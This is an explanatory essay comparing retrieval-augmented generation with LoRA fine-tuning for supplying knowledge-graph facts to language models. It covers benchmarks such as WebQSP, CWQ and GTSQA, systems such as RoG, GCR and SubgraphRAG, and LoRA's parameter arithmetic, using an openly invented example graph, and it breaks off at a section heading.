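# Retrieval versus Fine-Tuning for Putting Knowledge-Graph Facts into Language Models

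## Knowledge graphs, language models and the two places a fact can be stored

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities such as people, places, drugs or companies. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to answer questions. Its knowledge has gaps because the training text ends at some date, covers obscure subjects thinly, and usually contains nothing from an organisation's private records. Developers who want to fill those gaps from a knowledge graph have two main options. They can retrieve the relevant facts when someone asks a question and give them to the model with the question, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further until it gives the facts unaided. Much recent work does some of both.

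### Triples, hops and an invented graph

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, in that order. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, define a graph as a set of such triples drawn from E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R the set of relations. If each entity is a point and each triple an arrow from head to tail, the set becomes a graph in the mathematician's sense. Three triples are enough for a working example:

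- (Orvik Lab, director, Mara Voss)
- (Mara Voss, born in, Tarn)
- (Tarn, located in, Norland)

The laboratory, the person, the town and the country are all invented, so no model can know anything about them from earlier training. Answering the question "In which country was the director of Orvik Lab born?" means starting at Orvik Lab and following "director" to Mara Voss, "born in" to Tarn, and "located in" to Norland. Each step is a hop, so this is a three-hop question. No single triple contains both the laboratory and the country, and the question mentions neither Mara Voss nor Tarn. *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) classifies multi-hop questions as complex, along with those that add constraints or arithmetic ("the largest", "before 1990"), and observes that every extra relation enlarges the space a system has to search.

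Knowledge graphs differ widely in who can change them, and so in who could plant a false fact. Almost anyone can edit Wikidata, Wikipedia's general-purpose companion graph, with or without an account, although administrators lock some entries. Software extracts DBpedia's triples from Wikipedia, mainly from the summary boxes beside articles, so the usual way to change a DBpedia fact is to edit Wikipedia and wait for the next extraction. SNOMED CT, a graph of clinical terms used in patient records, is much more restricted. Its owner, the non-profit SNOMED International, controls the international edition, and national centres add extensions for their own countries. Other users can only request changes.

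### Weights and prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every possible next token using millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. When someone uses the model, it receives a prompt, which contains the question, any instructions and any other text the developer has added.

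A language model uses both its weights and its prompt to predict the next word, so a fact can be stored in either. Training a model on enough sentences about Mara Voss's birth in Tarn shifts the weights until "Tarn" becomes a likely continuation of "Mara Voss was born in". Putting one such sentence in the prompt also makes "Tarn" likely, without changing the weights.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the two stores their usual names. It calls the weights of its text generator parametric memory and the searchable index of Wikipedia passages non-parametric memory. Its clearest evidence that the stores are separate comes from a test on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders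 with the 2018 index, with no retraining between the two runs. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The generator's weights still contributed something, since on one question set the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

Researchers measure what the weights hold by testing the model without the outside store. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned triples into sentences with a gap. A model counts as knowing (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They treated the result as a lower bound, since a different wording might have drawn out a fact that theirs missed. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) did the same with ordinary questions and named the set-up closed-book question answering. *NanoKnow*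 (2026) compares closed-book answers with answers given alongside a relevant passage, for small models of several sizes. Larger models recalled more, and every model improved a lot with the passage, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models. If that pattern holds for larger models still, results from small models will overstate what retrieval adds to the strongest models of late 2026, at least for facts that were in their training text, which those about Orvik Lab were not.

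Later work suggests that the two stores can be largely separated, but also that facts can move from one to the other. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) kept most facts out of the weights by training on anonymised text. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% on Petroni and colleagues' test after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text. When models trained this way answered from a supplied text, their confidence tracked their accuracy somewhat better than ordinary models' confidence did. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) instead moves retrieved knowledge into trained parameters. A model that can read the retrieved evidence acts as teacher, and a small added memory learns to correct the same model's predictions when it works without the evidence.

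*Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) sets out the positions in what was already a standing debate over which store is preferable. Language models are ready to use on many tasks and handle varied language well, but they do markedly worse on Wikidata facts about obscure entities than on those about popular ones, and a bad fact is harder to remove from weights than from a graph. Graphs cover the obscure entities and show where an answer came from, but they are expensive to build and never complete.

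### What counts as injecting knowledge

Comparing the two options needs a definition of success that does not favour either. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, supply one. Take a set of N multiple-choice questions and let the model's knowledge score be the share it answers correctly. With L options per question, the model has some knowledge of the subject if its score beats 1/L, the rate for blind guessing. Now let M be the model and B a store of facts relevant to the questions. Knowledge injection is any transformation F that produces

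M′ = F(M, B), where score(M′) > score(M).

F may change the model's weights or only its input. Ovadia and colleagues compare these options to studying a textbook before an exam and having it only during the exam. Their B was a body of text, but the definition also applies if B is a set of triples.

Under this definition, as they acknowledge, a model that reasons well can score above chance on a subject it has never encountered. Asked whether Orvik Lab's director was born in Norland, Peru, Chad or Laos, a model might pick Norland because the names sound vaguely Scandinavian. Training can also raise the score without adding new facts, for example by giving the model practice with the question format. This second possibility causes most of the confusion in this literature, because researchers may train a model on a knowledge graph for any of three purposes.

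Some want to store the facts in the model, so that it answers "Norland" without access to the graph. Others want to teach the model to search or read a graph. Such a model learns to answer a question about a director's country of birth by following the path director, born in, located in, and it can do this for laboratories it has never encountered. A third group wants to predict facts missing from the graph. Given the Orvik triples, a model trained for this might predict (Mara Voss, citizen of, Norland), which is plausible but is not in the graph and may be false.

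Deleting (Mara Voss, born in, Tarn) from the graph after training shows how the three aims differ. A model that has stored the facts still answers "Norland", whereas one that has learned to search the graph now fails, as it should. A model built for prediction may rate the deleted triple as likely, as intended, but that rating is not evidence that anyone recorded the fact. Papers on all three aims describe their work as joining language models to knowledge graphs, and all three may use the same training method, so a gain reported for one aim is little evidence of a gain on the others.

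### From KG-BERT to LoRA

In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) trained an early system to search Freebase, a large public knowledge graph that has since closed, by turning English questions into formal queries. They pointed out that the answer to "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" may change when someone updates the graph, while the query stays the same.

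*KG-BERT* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019) introduced prediction with a pre-trained language model. It wrote each triple out as text and trained BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, to separate true triples from corrupted ones in which a random entity had replaced the head or the tail. On two standard datasets, it classified triples with 93.5% and 90.4% accuracy. But a model can classify triples accurately and still be nearly useless for looking up a missing entity. *KGLM* (2022) reports that KG-BERT ranked the correct entity first only 4.1% of the time, although its average rank of 97 was much better than the previous best method's 719.

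*K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early example of storing facts in a model's parameters. Previous methods had updated all of a model's weights, so each new batch of knowledge tended to overwrite the last. Wang and colleagues instead froze RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter relative of BERT, and attached an adapter, a separate trainable module of about 42 million parameters. They trained the adapter on 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences matched to Wikidata triples, teaching it to name the relation between two marked entities. An adapter without this training did slightly worse than plain RoBERTa at sorting entities into types, so extra parameters alone did not explain the trained adapter's gain on that task. The factual adapter also raised the share of exactly right answers on SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, from 59.0% to 61.9%. However, the models were given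 retrieved paragraphs with the questions, so this gain could have come from either better recall of facts or better reading of the paragraphs.

Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation a few months later. On WebQuestions, a set of real questions typed into Google, their system answered 45.5% correctly with a 400-million-parameter generator. T5, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters, answered 37.4% correctly, or 44.7% after extra training aimed at names and dates. Lewis and colleagues retrieved passages of text, and graph retrieval adapted their idea to supply triples instead.

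LoRA, now the dominant fine-tuning method, was originally designed to adapt one large model to many tasks without keeping a full copy for each. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the model's weights and trained a small low-rank addition to them. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, this cut the stored file per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They tested the method on tasks such as summarising conversations and translating English into database queries, but did not examine whether so small an addition can also hold thousands of separate facts.

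### The question sets and the scores

Two question sets dominate the evidence on graphs, and one was derived from the other. WebQuestions came first, with answers from paid crowd workers. According to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020), 84% of its questions are simple. Yih and colleagues re-annotated WebQuestions with queries over the last version of Freebase, from August 2015, and dropped the questions Freebase could not answer. The resulting set, WebQSP, has 4,737 questions, 1,639 of them for testing.

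In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) then built ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of 34,689 questions, by automatically extending WebQSP's queries and paying people to rephrase the results in natural English. About 45% are compositions, which chain one fact to another as the Orvik question does. An example from the dataset is "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" Another 45% are conjunctions, where the answer must satisfy two conditions, and the rest ask for comparisons or superlatives.

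Many of these questions have several right answers, and so papers report different scores. A hit is the most lenient: the question counts if at least one right entity appears in the response. The stricter Hits@1 looks only at the top-ranked answer. F1 balances precision, the share of given answers that are right, against recall, the share of right answers given:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

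Exact match requires the whole answer set to be right. Suppose, for this example only, that Norland has four towns (Tarn, Elmsay, Brack and Hovd) and the question asks for all of them. Pell is a town outside Norland.

| Answer given | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Tarn, Elmsay, Pell | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Tarn, Elmsay, Brack, Hovd | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
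| Pell | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Published F1 figures for WebQSP are usually averages over questions. The best system of Yih and colleagues had an average F1 of 71.7 but got the complete answer set right for 63.9% of questions, a sizeable gap between the two measures. A hit rate from one paper cannot be compared with an F1 from another.

The answer keys also have problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.3% of 300 CWQ examples factually correct. Some keys were wrong from the start, such as the one that gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others are out of date, such as the one that still lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Literal string comparison also marks "Australian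 dollar" wrong when the key has "AUD". Yih and colleagues had found 94% of their labels correct in a sample of 50. Ageing explains some of the difference, and the 2025 audit also marked down badly posed questions, but a gap that large probably reflects different standards too.

Outdated answers distort comparisons between two methods on the same questions less than they distort absolute scores, but they can still favor one method. A system that retrieves from the old Freebase will return Humala and be marked correct, while a model that has learned of a later president from its training text will be marked wrong. Popular facts cause a different problem, because the model may already know them. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on another set of Freebase questions without a graph, and it answered 90.4% correctly. On questions like those, a high score for a system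 with a graph is little evidence that the graph helped unless the same model has also been tested without it.

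## The case for retrieving graph facts when a question is asked

Graph retrieval leaves a model's weights alone and changes only what the model reads. Two formulas describe most systems of this kind:

subgraph = Retriever(question; graph)

answer = Model(question, subgraph)

A subgraph is a selection of the graph's triples. The retriever can search the whole graph, but the model receives only the selection, so it cannot use a triple that the retriever missed. Freebase, the graph behind WebQSP and CWQ, has about 126 million triples, too many to fit in a prompt, so some selection is unavoidable. Most of the research therefore goes into the retriever, and the main systems differ mostly in how they choose triples.

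### The Orvik Lab question, step by step

To answer the question "In which country was the director of Orvik Lab born?", the system starts with entity linking, which matches the words "Orvik Lab" to the right entity in the graph. The search begins from that entity, called the seed. The standard tests supply the seed, so published scores exclude linking errors.

Next, the system usually extracts the region around the seed, because many retrievers are too slow to run on a full graph. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) points out that a widely reused set of regions for CWQ extends only two hops from the seeds, although some questions need four. A two-hop region around Orvik Lab contains Mara Voss and Tarn but not Norland, so no retriever could find the answer in it.

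A wider region of the graph may also contain triples that the question doesn't need, such as the lab's own location, (Orvik Lab, located in, Pell), and Mara Voss's field of research. A good retriever keeps only the three triples that lead to Norland. The system then writes these into the prompt, usually one per line, and adds the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model can work out the answer, "Norland", from those lines.

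### Triples or sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) found that language models generally produced more exact matches when given facts as shuffled triples than as sentences. Some developers convert triples into prose because models are trained mostly on sentences. The researchers took the triples needed for questions from three Wikidata question sets and added controlled numbers of neighbouring triples. They gave the same facts to ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, in forms ranging from shuffled triples to template-built sentences to fluent prose from a text-generation model. Scores tended to fall as the text became more fluent.

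The text-generation model might have garbled some of the facts, so a second test used documents that people had written and annotated with triples. On one-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 answered 59.2% correctly from the article and 75.5% from the shuffled triples. On three-hop questions about biomedical abstracts, it answered 8.1% correctly from the abstract and 19.7% from the triples. This test favours triples, because the questions came from the triples and the articles contain a lot of other information. The template sentences in the first test are a fairer comparison because they contained the same facts as the triples, and they still did worse.

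GPT-4's gap on the one-hop Wikipedia questions was 16 points, almost as large as ChatGPT's 18, so the better model did not obviously need triples less. Both models are now old, and the later evidence is indirect. In tests described below, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, answers well from 200 retrieved triples at a time. This shows that newer models can use triples, but not that they work better with triples than with sentences.

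### Finding a path: RoG and GCR

One way to choose triples is to look for a path from the seed to the answer. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to write a plan before any search takes place. Their system is known as RoG. A plan is a sequence of relations, and for the Orvik question it would be director, born in, located in. A program follows that sequence from Orvik Lab and collects every chain of triples that fits. The same model then reads the chains and writes the answer. With z for a relation path,

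P(answer | question, graph) = Σ_z P(answer | question, z, graph) × P(z | question).

The last factor does not contain the graph, because the model writes its plan from what it learned in training about the graph's relations. Only the search that follows uses the facts. Luo and colleagues built plans from relations because relations change less often than entities, so a plan can stay the same when the facts change, as can the formal queries of Yih and colleagues.

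RoG had a hit rate of 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ, with F1 scores of 70.8 and 56.2. When Luo and colleagues removed the retrieved paths, F1 fell to 49.7 on WebQSP and 33.8 on CWQ. With random paths, F1 was 35.2 on WebQSP, lower than with no paths, and 37.6 on CWQ, slightly higher than with no paths.

RoG's hit rates were somewhat inflated because it had trained on WebQSP and CWQ together, and test questions from each dataset leaked into the other's training set. Li, Miao and Li (2024) found in *Simple Is Effective* that more than half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, appear among CWQ's training questions. When they trained RoG on each dataset separately, its hit rate fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on WebQSP and from 61.9% to 60.6% on CWQ.

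A plan written from memory can also name a relation that the graph lacks, or one that leads nowhere from the seed. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces GCR, a successor to RoG that rules this out. GCR first lists every path within two hops of the seed and stores them in a prefix tree, a structure in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. A language model then generates a path token by token, while the program sets the probability of any token that does not continue a stored path to zero. After "Orvik Lab, director", the only possible continuation is "Mara Voss", even if the model gave another name a higher probability. Once the path is complete, the model writes a candidate answer without this restriction.

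In the main version, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B generates ten paths with candidate answers, and a larger general model draws the final answer from them. With GPT-4o-mini as the general model, GCR reached hit rates of 92.2% on WebQSP and 75.8% on CWQ, and F1 scores of 74.1 and 61.7. These results depend on fine-tuning as well as the restriction, because a graph contains many valid paths and the model has to learn which ones answer the question. Under the same restriction, Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning reached a hit rate of only 28.3%, while a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters reached 87.5%.

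Luo and colleagues describe GCR's reasoning as free of hallucination, meaning that every path it generates exists in the graph. This guarantee is useful. When they tested the model on CWQ without restricting it to paths in the graph, the hit rate hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph. For example, when asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model gave a path to Tampa but correctly answered Mobile.

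A path that exists in the graph can still fail to justify the answer. In another of the paper's examples, the question is who Niall Ferguson's wife is. GCR's path runs from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right and both triples are in the graph, but two people who have a child together aren't necessarily married. A false triple would also pass the check if it were in the graph. Paths are also limited to two hops, so those stored for Orvik Lab would end at Tarn.

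### Scoring every triple separately: SubgraphRAG

Li and colleagues gave up on paths. Their retriever, SubgraphRAG, gives each triple t its own probability p(t) of being useful for the question, so the probability of a whole subgraph is a product:

P(subgraph | question, graph) = ∏ p(t) over the triples kept × ∏ (1 − p(t)) over the triples left out.

The retriever scores each triple independently of which others it keeps, so it can score them all in parallel and take the top 100 or 200. The selected triples can form a subgraph of any shape. But a triple such as (Tarn, located in, Norland) shares no names with the question, so comparing wording alone might rank it low.

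SubgraphRAG deals with this by encoding distance from the seed. It gives the seed the value 1 and every other entity 0. In each round, each entity's new value is the average of the values of the entities whose arrows point to it, and a parallel calculation follows the arrows in reverse. In the three-triple Orvik graph, Mara Voss gets a 1 in the first round and Tarn gets a 1 in the second. Tarn's second-round value shows that the head of the triple (Tarn, located in, Norland) is two steps from the lab. If ten other people in the graph had also been born in Tarn, that value would be 1/11, which is still nonzero. A small neural network combines these values with numerical representations of the question and the triple's two entities and relation, and outputs p(t).

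On the WebQSP test questions, SubgraphRAG's retrieval took 6 seconds of computing, not counting queries to the graph, compared with 948 for RoG. It found an average of 94% of a question's answer entities, compared with 81% for RoG. The language model that receives the triples needs no training. With GPT-4o-mini and 200 triples, SubgraphRAG's hit rates were 90.5% on WebQSP and 63.5% on CWQ, with F1 scores of 77.8 and 54.7. With Llama 3.1 8B and 100 triples, the hit rates were 86.6% and 57.0%. The same Llama model without any triples scored 51.9% and 32.3%.

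Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the reading model, partly to save computation and partly so that developers can use commercial models whose weights they cannot change. They also worried that fine-tuning would raise test accuracy but weaken the model's general reasoning and its ability to explain an answer.

### Writing a query: LinkQ

A language model can also hand the search to a database. For the Orvik question it would write something like this, in a simplified form of SPARQL, the language for querying Wikidata:

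```
SELECT ?country WHERE {
  Orvik_Lab  director    ?person .
  ?person    born_in     ?town .
  ?town      located_in  ?country . }
```

The database returns every entity that matches the query, across any number of hops, and can also count and compare. The model only writes the query, so if the query is right, the answer is as accurate and complete as the graph.

Older systems trained for this task did well on simple questions. In Luo and colleagues' RoG paper, a 2022 query-writing system called RnG-KBQA has an F1 of 76.2 on WebQSP, above RoG's 70.8. On CWQ, which needs more complicated queries, the best query-writing system they list has an F1 of 37.4.

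LinkQ needs no such training. Wikidata identifies entities and relations by codes (Portugal is Q45), which a model is prone to getting wrong, so LinkQ has GPT-4 look them up and explore the graph before writing the query. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) tested LinkQ on 120 human-written questions from the Mintaka dataset. Each question was tried three times and counted as correct if any attempt succeeded, which is a generous standard. LinkQ answered 91.7% of the comparison questions, 75% of the multi-hop questions and 54.2% of those whose answer had to meet two conditions. Without LinkQ, GPT-4's queries answered 16.7% of the multi-hop questions and 12.5% of the two-condition ones.

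LinkQ typically fails by returning an empty result. In a trial with two cybersecurity specialists, it sometimes reported that a graph had no relevant data when the data was there, because GPT-4 had not explored the graph enough to see how to build the query. The specialists knew the graph and could often correct the query, but most users would not be able to. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models of late 2026 write far better code, so these scores probably understate what the approach can do now.

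### Searching over several turns

RoG must plan before it retrieves any facts, whereas an agent, a model that acts in several turns, can look at the graph as it goes. Think-on-Graph (ToG), for example, shows a language model the neighbours of the seed, keeps the most promising few, and repeats from those until the model judges that it has enough. Other researchers report hit rates of 82.6% on WebQSP and about 68% on CWQ for ToG with GPT-4, although Li and colleagues could not reproduce its performance with the published code. ToG is also slow, averaging 11.6 calls to the language model and 16 seconds per WebQSP question in Luo and colleagues' measurements, against 2 calls and 3.6 seconds for GCR.

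ToG relies on prompting alone. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning by Exploration*, instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to explore the graph. At each step, the model receives the question, the paths so far and everything next to their end points, and it outputs any answers it has found and the paths to extend. It first learned by imitating correct explorations. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, a program scored the model's attempts, rewarding correct answers and real paths, including ones missing from the examples it had imitated, and penalising wrong answers and triples not in the graph.

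The resulting agent, RoE, had hit rates of 89.1% on WebQSP and 66.5% on CWQ, with F1 scores of 74.8 and 53.2. Han and colleagues also report results for other systems built on the same Llama model, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons available. RoG's hit rates were 78.6% on WebQSP and 53.8% on CWQ, and SubgraphRAG's were 86.6% and 57.0%. Exploration thus helped more on CWQ, where the questions need more steps.

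### What supporters of retrieval claim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* that specialist data differ so much from a model's original training text that it is hard to add new knowledge by fine-tuning without damaging the old. They also cite Google research on the risk that learning new facts this way makes a model hallucinate or forget. Retrieval cannot do this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights.

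The first argument for retrieval is that an answer can come with its source. The answer "Norland" comes with three triples, and anyone who doubts it can check each one and correct the graph if it is wrong. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the question was about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. RoG answered Busch Stadium and showed its path through the St. Louis Cardinals. ChatGPT, without the graph, named Sportsman's Park, where the Cardinals played in 1946. That is a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question, although the paper calls it a hallucination. RoG's path at least lets a reader see how it interpreted the question.

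Supporters also value retrieval because it keeps the facts in the graph and leaves the reading and reasoning to the model, so a developer can replace either. ChatGPT's score on WebQSP rose from 66.8% to 81.5% without further training when Luo and colleagues gave it paths found by RoG. GCR kept its trained path generator when a medical graph replaced Freebase, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on medical exam questions from 75% to 79%.

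Adding a new fact therefore requires no training. If Orvik Lab appoints a new director, someone edits the graph and the next answer reflects the change. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues' system named different political leaders when they swapped its Wikipedia index for another.

I think the last claim is the strongest, but the other two need qualifying.

A model may display a source it did not use. GCR's unrestricted runs often gave a correct answer with a false path, and a model that reads 200 triples may still answer from its weights. Only a database query guarantees that the answer comes from particular triples.

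The separation of facts from skill breaks down when the retriever has learned patterns specific to one graph. Han and colleagues trained RoG's retriever on WebQSP and then tested it on MetaQA, which uses a graph about films, and on PathQuestion, which uses part of Freebase with the relations renamed. It retrieved no correct answers on either. Changing "director" to "headed by" in the Orvik graph could have the same effect, even though the facts would not change. But RoE, also trained on WebQSP, had a hit rate of 93.9% on MetaQA, compared with 52.3% for the next best system. So a new triple with a familiar relation needs no training, but a new kind of relation may, depending on the retriever.

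The case for retrieval also assumes that someone has checked the graph. Much of the survey by Zhang and colleagues concerns GraphRAG, in which software first builds the graph from documents. Some versions answer from the extracted triples, while others use the graph as an index to the original passages. If the software misread a document, a reader who traces an answer back to a triple won't see the error, but one who can trace it to the original passage might.

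### GTSQA, a test that records the evidence

Most of the scores above come from WebQSP and CWQ, which Cattaneo and colleagues argue are now poor tests for distinguishing good retrievers from bad ones. Earlier audits found wrong and outdated answers, and scores on some of the older sets are also close to the maximum. Only 34.5% of WebQSP's test questions need more than one hop, and none needs more than two. Neither WebQSP nor CWQ records which triples a question requires, so a wrong answer could come from the retriever or from the model that reads its output.

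Their remedy is SynthKGQA, a program that generates questions from a graph. It samples a small connected piece of the graph, and a language model uses that piece to write a question, its answer, the triples needed to answer it and a formal query. The program then runs the query on the graph and discards the question if the results do not include the stated answer. Cattaneo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Wikidata to produce GTSQA, a set of 32,099 questions, of which 1,622 are for testing.

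The test questions are harder than the older ones. About 70% mention two or more entities, and 31% need at least three hops. Answering a question requires every entity it mentions. Almost half the questions need an arrangement of triples that never occurs in the training questions, and 37% involve a relation that never occurs there.

As a final check, GPT-4o-mini also had to answer each test question correctly twice when given exactly the right triples. Only 8 of 1,630 candidate questions failed. A capable model with the right evidence should therefore get nearly every question right, so most errors on GTSQA suggest a problem with the retriever.

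The table gives hit rates as percentages. For WebQSP and CWQ, the model in brackets generated the final answers. For GTSQA, every system used the same reader, named in the column heading.

| System | WebQSP | CWQ | GTSQA, GPT-4o-mini | GTSQA, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR (GPT-4o-mini) | 92.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 | 56.6 |
| SubgraphRAG, 200 triples (GPT-4o-mini) | 90.5 | 63.5 | 61.6 | 78.2 |
| RoG (Llama 2 7B) | 85.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 67.5 |
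| ToG (GPT-4) | 82.6 | 68.5 | 45.7 | 53.0 |
| No graph | – | – | 20.9 | 31.4 |

Retrieval clearly helps, since even ToG beats the same reader without a graph by more than 20 points. GCR leads on both older datasets but falls behind RoG on GTSQA. GCR's two-hop limit, which Cattaneo and colleagues kept because longer paths took impractically long to index, explains much of this, but GCR also trailed RoG on some two-hop questions. ToG found the answer entity in the graph for only 36% of questions, yet its hit rate with GPT-5-mini was 53%. It is designed to fall back on the model's own knowledge when its search runs out, so some of its correct answers did not come from the graph.

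SubgraphRAG performed best by retrieving many triples. It found 79% of the necessary triples, compared with 55% for RoG, although only about 1% of what it retrieved was necessary. GPT-5-mini evidently handled the unnecessary triples well, and it kept improving with more triples after smaller readers had stopped. Dai and colleagues, however, found that noisy or incomplete subgraphs hurt larger models more than smaller ones. The two results need not conflict, because Dai and colleagues used older models and a missing triple may do more harm than an extra one.

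All the systems did badly on questions that combine three or more entities, such as "Which Thai singer from Suphan Buri plays the guitar?", even when the answer was one hop away. Agents and path-based retrievers search from Thailand, Suphan Buri and the guitar more or less independently. Each search finds many people, and the systems have no good way to favour the person who appears in all of them. SubgraphRAG handled unfamiliar relations well but struggled with unfamiliar arrangements of triples, especially when the question required a further step after combining several conditions.

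Part of the problem is how developers train retrievers. Without a record of the right triples, they have used the shortest path from the seed to the answer instead. Suppose the Orvik graph placed the laboratory in Norland. The shortest path from Orvik Lab to Norland would then be a single "located in" triple, and a retriever trained on that example would learn to retrieve the laboratory's location for a question about the director's birthplace. GTSQA has real cases of this, such as a question about the canonisation status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct path goes through his son and grandson, but Gregory is himself a saint, so the shortest path skips both. For four-hop questions, more than 72% of the necessary triples lie off the shortest paths. Training on the correct triples instead raised hit rates with GPT-5-mini from 64.2% to 67.5% for RoG and from 75.1% to 78.2%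 for SubgraphRAG.

GTSQA is easier than real use in some respects. It supplies the seeds and a region of at most 30,000 triples for each question. Cattaneo and colleagues put back any triple a question needs that was lost when the region was cut out, though they also added similar paths as decoys. A language model wrote the questions, which may make them more regular than people's questions. In a check of 150 test questions, both human annotators found the match between question and query at least mostly right in 92% of cases.

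GTSQA also relies heavily on facts that models do not know, so retrieval has a lot of room to help. GPT-4.1 without a graph answers 34.0% of its questions, against 65.0% of WebQSP's in the comparison by Han and colleagues. Retrieval can still help on more familiar questions, such as Mintaka's. GPT-5-mini answers 79.1% of them without retrieval, and with a retriever trained on GTSQA it reached 85.8% using SubgraphRAG but only 79.7% using RoG.

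## The case for training graph facts into the weights with LoRA

On GTSQA, most errors began with a retriever that missed a necessary triple. A model with the facts in its weights needs no retriever. When asked which country the director of Orvik Lab was born in, it processes only the question, which is about a dozen tokens. SubgraphRAG would add up to 200 triples to that question, or roughly 3,000 tokens at 15 per triple, and ToG would call a language model about a dozen times. A trained model also needs no entity linking or database, so it can run on a machine with no access to the graph, but its answers come without triples for a reader to check.

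LoRA does shorten answering time, at least for repeated questions about the same material. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 30 questions about one long story. The model answered faster with a LoRA adapter trained on the story than with the story, or passages retrieved from it, in the prompt. This comparison leaves out training time, so the adapter saves time overall only if people ask enough questions before the facts change.

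The case for training therefore depends on how many facts an adapter can hold, and on whether the model can use them.

### What LoRA trains

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W₀ turns a list of numbers x into another list, W₀x, which the model passes on. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

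W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r × (m + n) numbers, compared with m × n in W₀. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, a developer can keep A and B as a separate file or add BA to W₀ permanently.

At rank 1, A is a single row, and Ax is a single number that measures how well the input matches one pattern. B is a single column, which the model adds to the output in proportion to that number. In an idealised case, the pattern would match text about Mara Voss's birthplace and the column would make "Tarn" a more likely next word. Each extra unit of rank adds another pattern and column. Real training spreads a fact over many matrices and uses the same pattern for many facts, so an adapter's rank is not the number of facts it can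 store.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each has attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and three feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. The feed-forward matrices convert between lists of 4,096 and 14,336 numbers. A rank-1 addition to one of them has 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 parameters, compared with 58.7 million in the matrix itself. For all three matrices in every layer, the total is

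3 × 32 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 1,769,472 parameters,

or about 0.02% of the model. At two bytes each, they take up 3.5 megabytes. The count grows in proportion to the rank, to 28 million at rank 16 and 1.8 billion at rank 1,024. An adapter of rank 1,024 is more than a fifth the size of the model, so "low-rank" no longer means small.

The feed-forward matrices seem to be a better place to store facts than the attention matrices. In every setting Back and colleagues tried, adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone memorised more than adapters on the attention matrices alone. Adapters on the first 16 layers also generally did better than adapters on the last 16. But some low-rank adapters restricted to part of the model failed to train reliably, so the main experiments used LoRA on both kinds of matrix in all layers.

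### From triples to training examples

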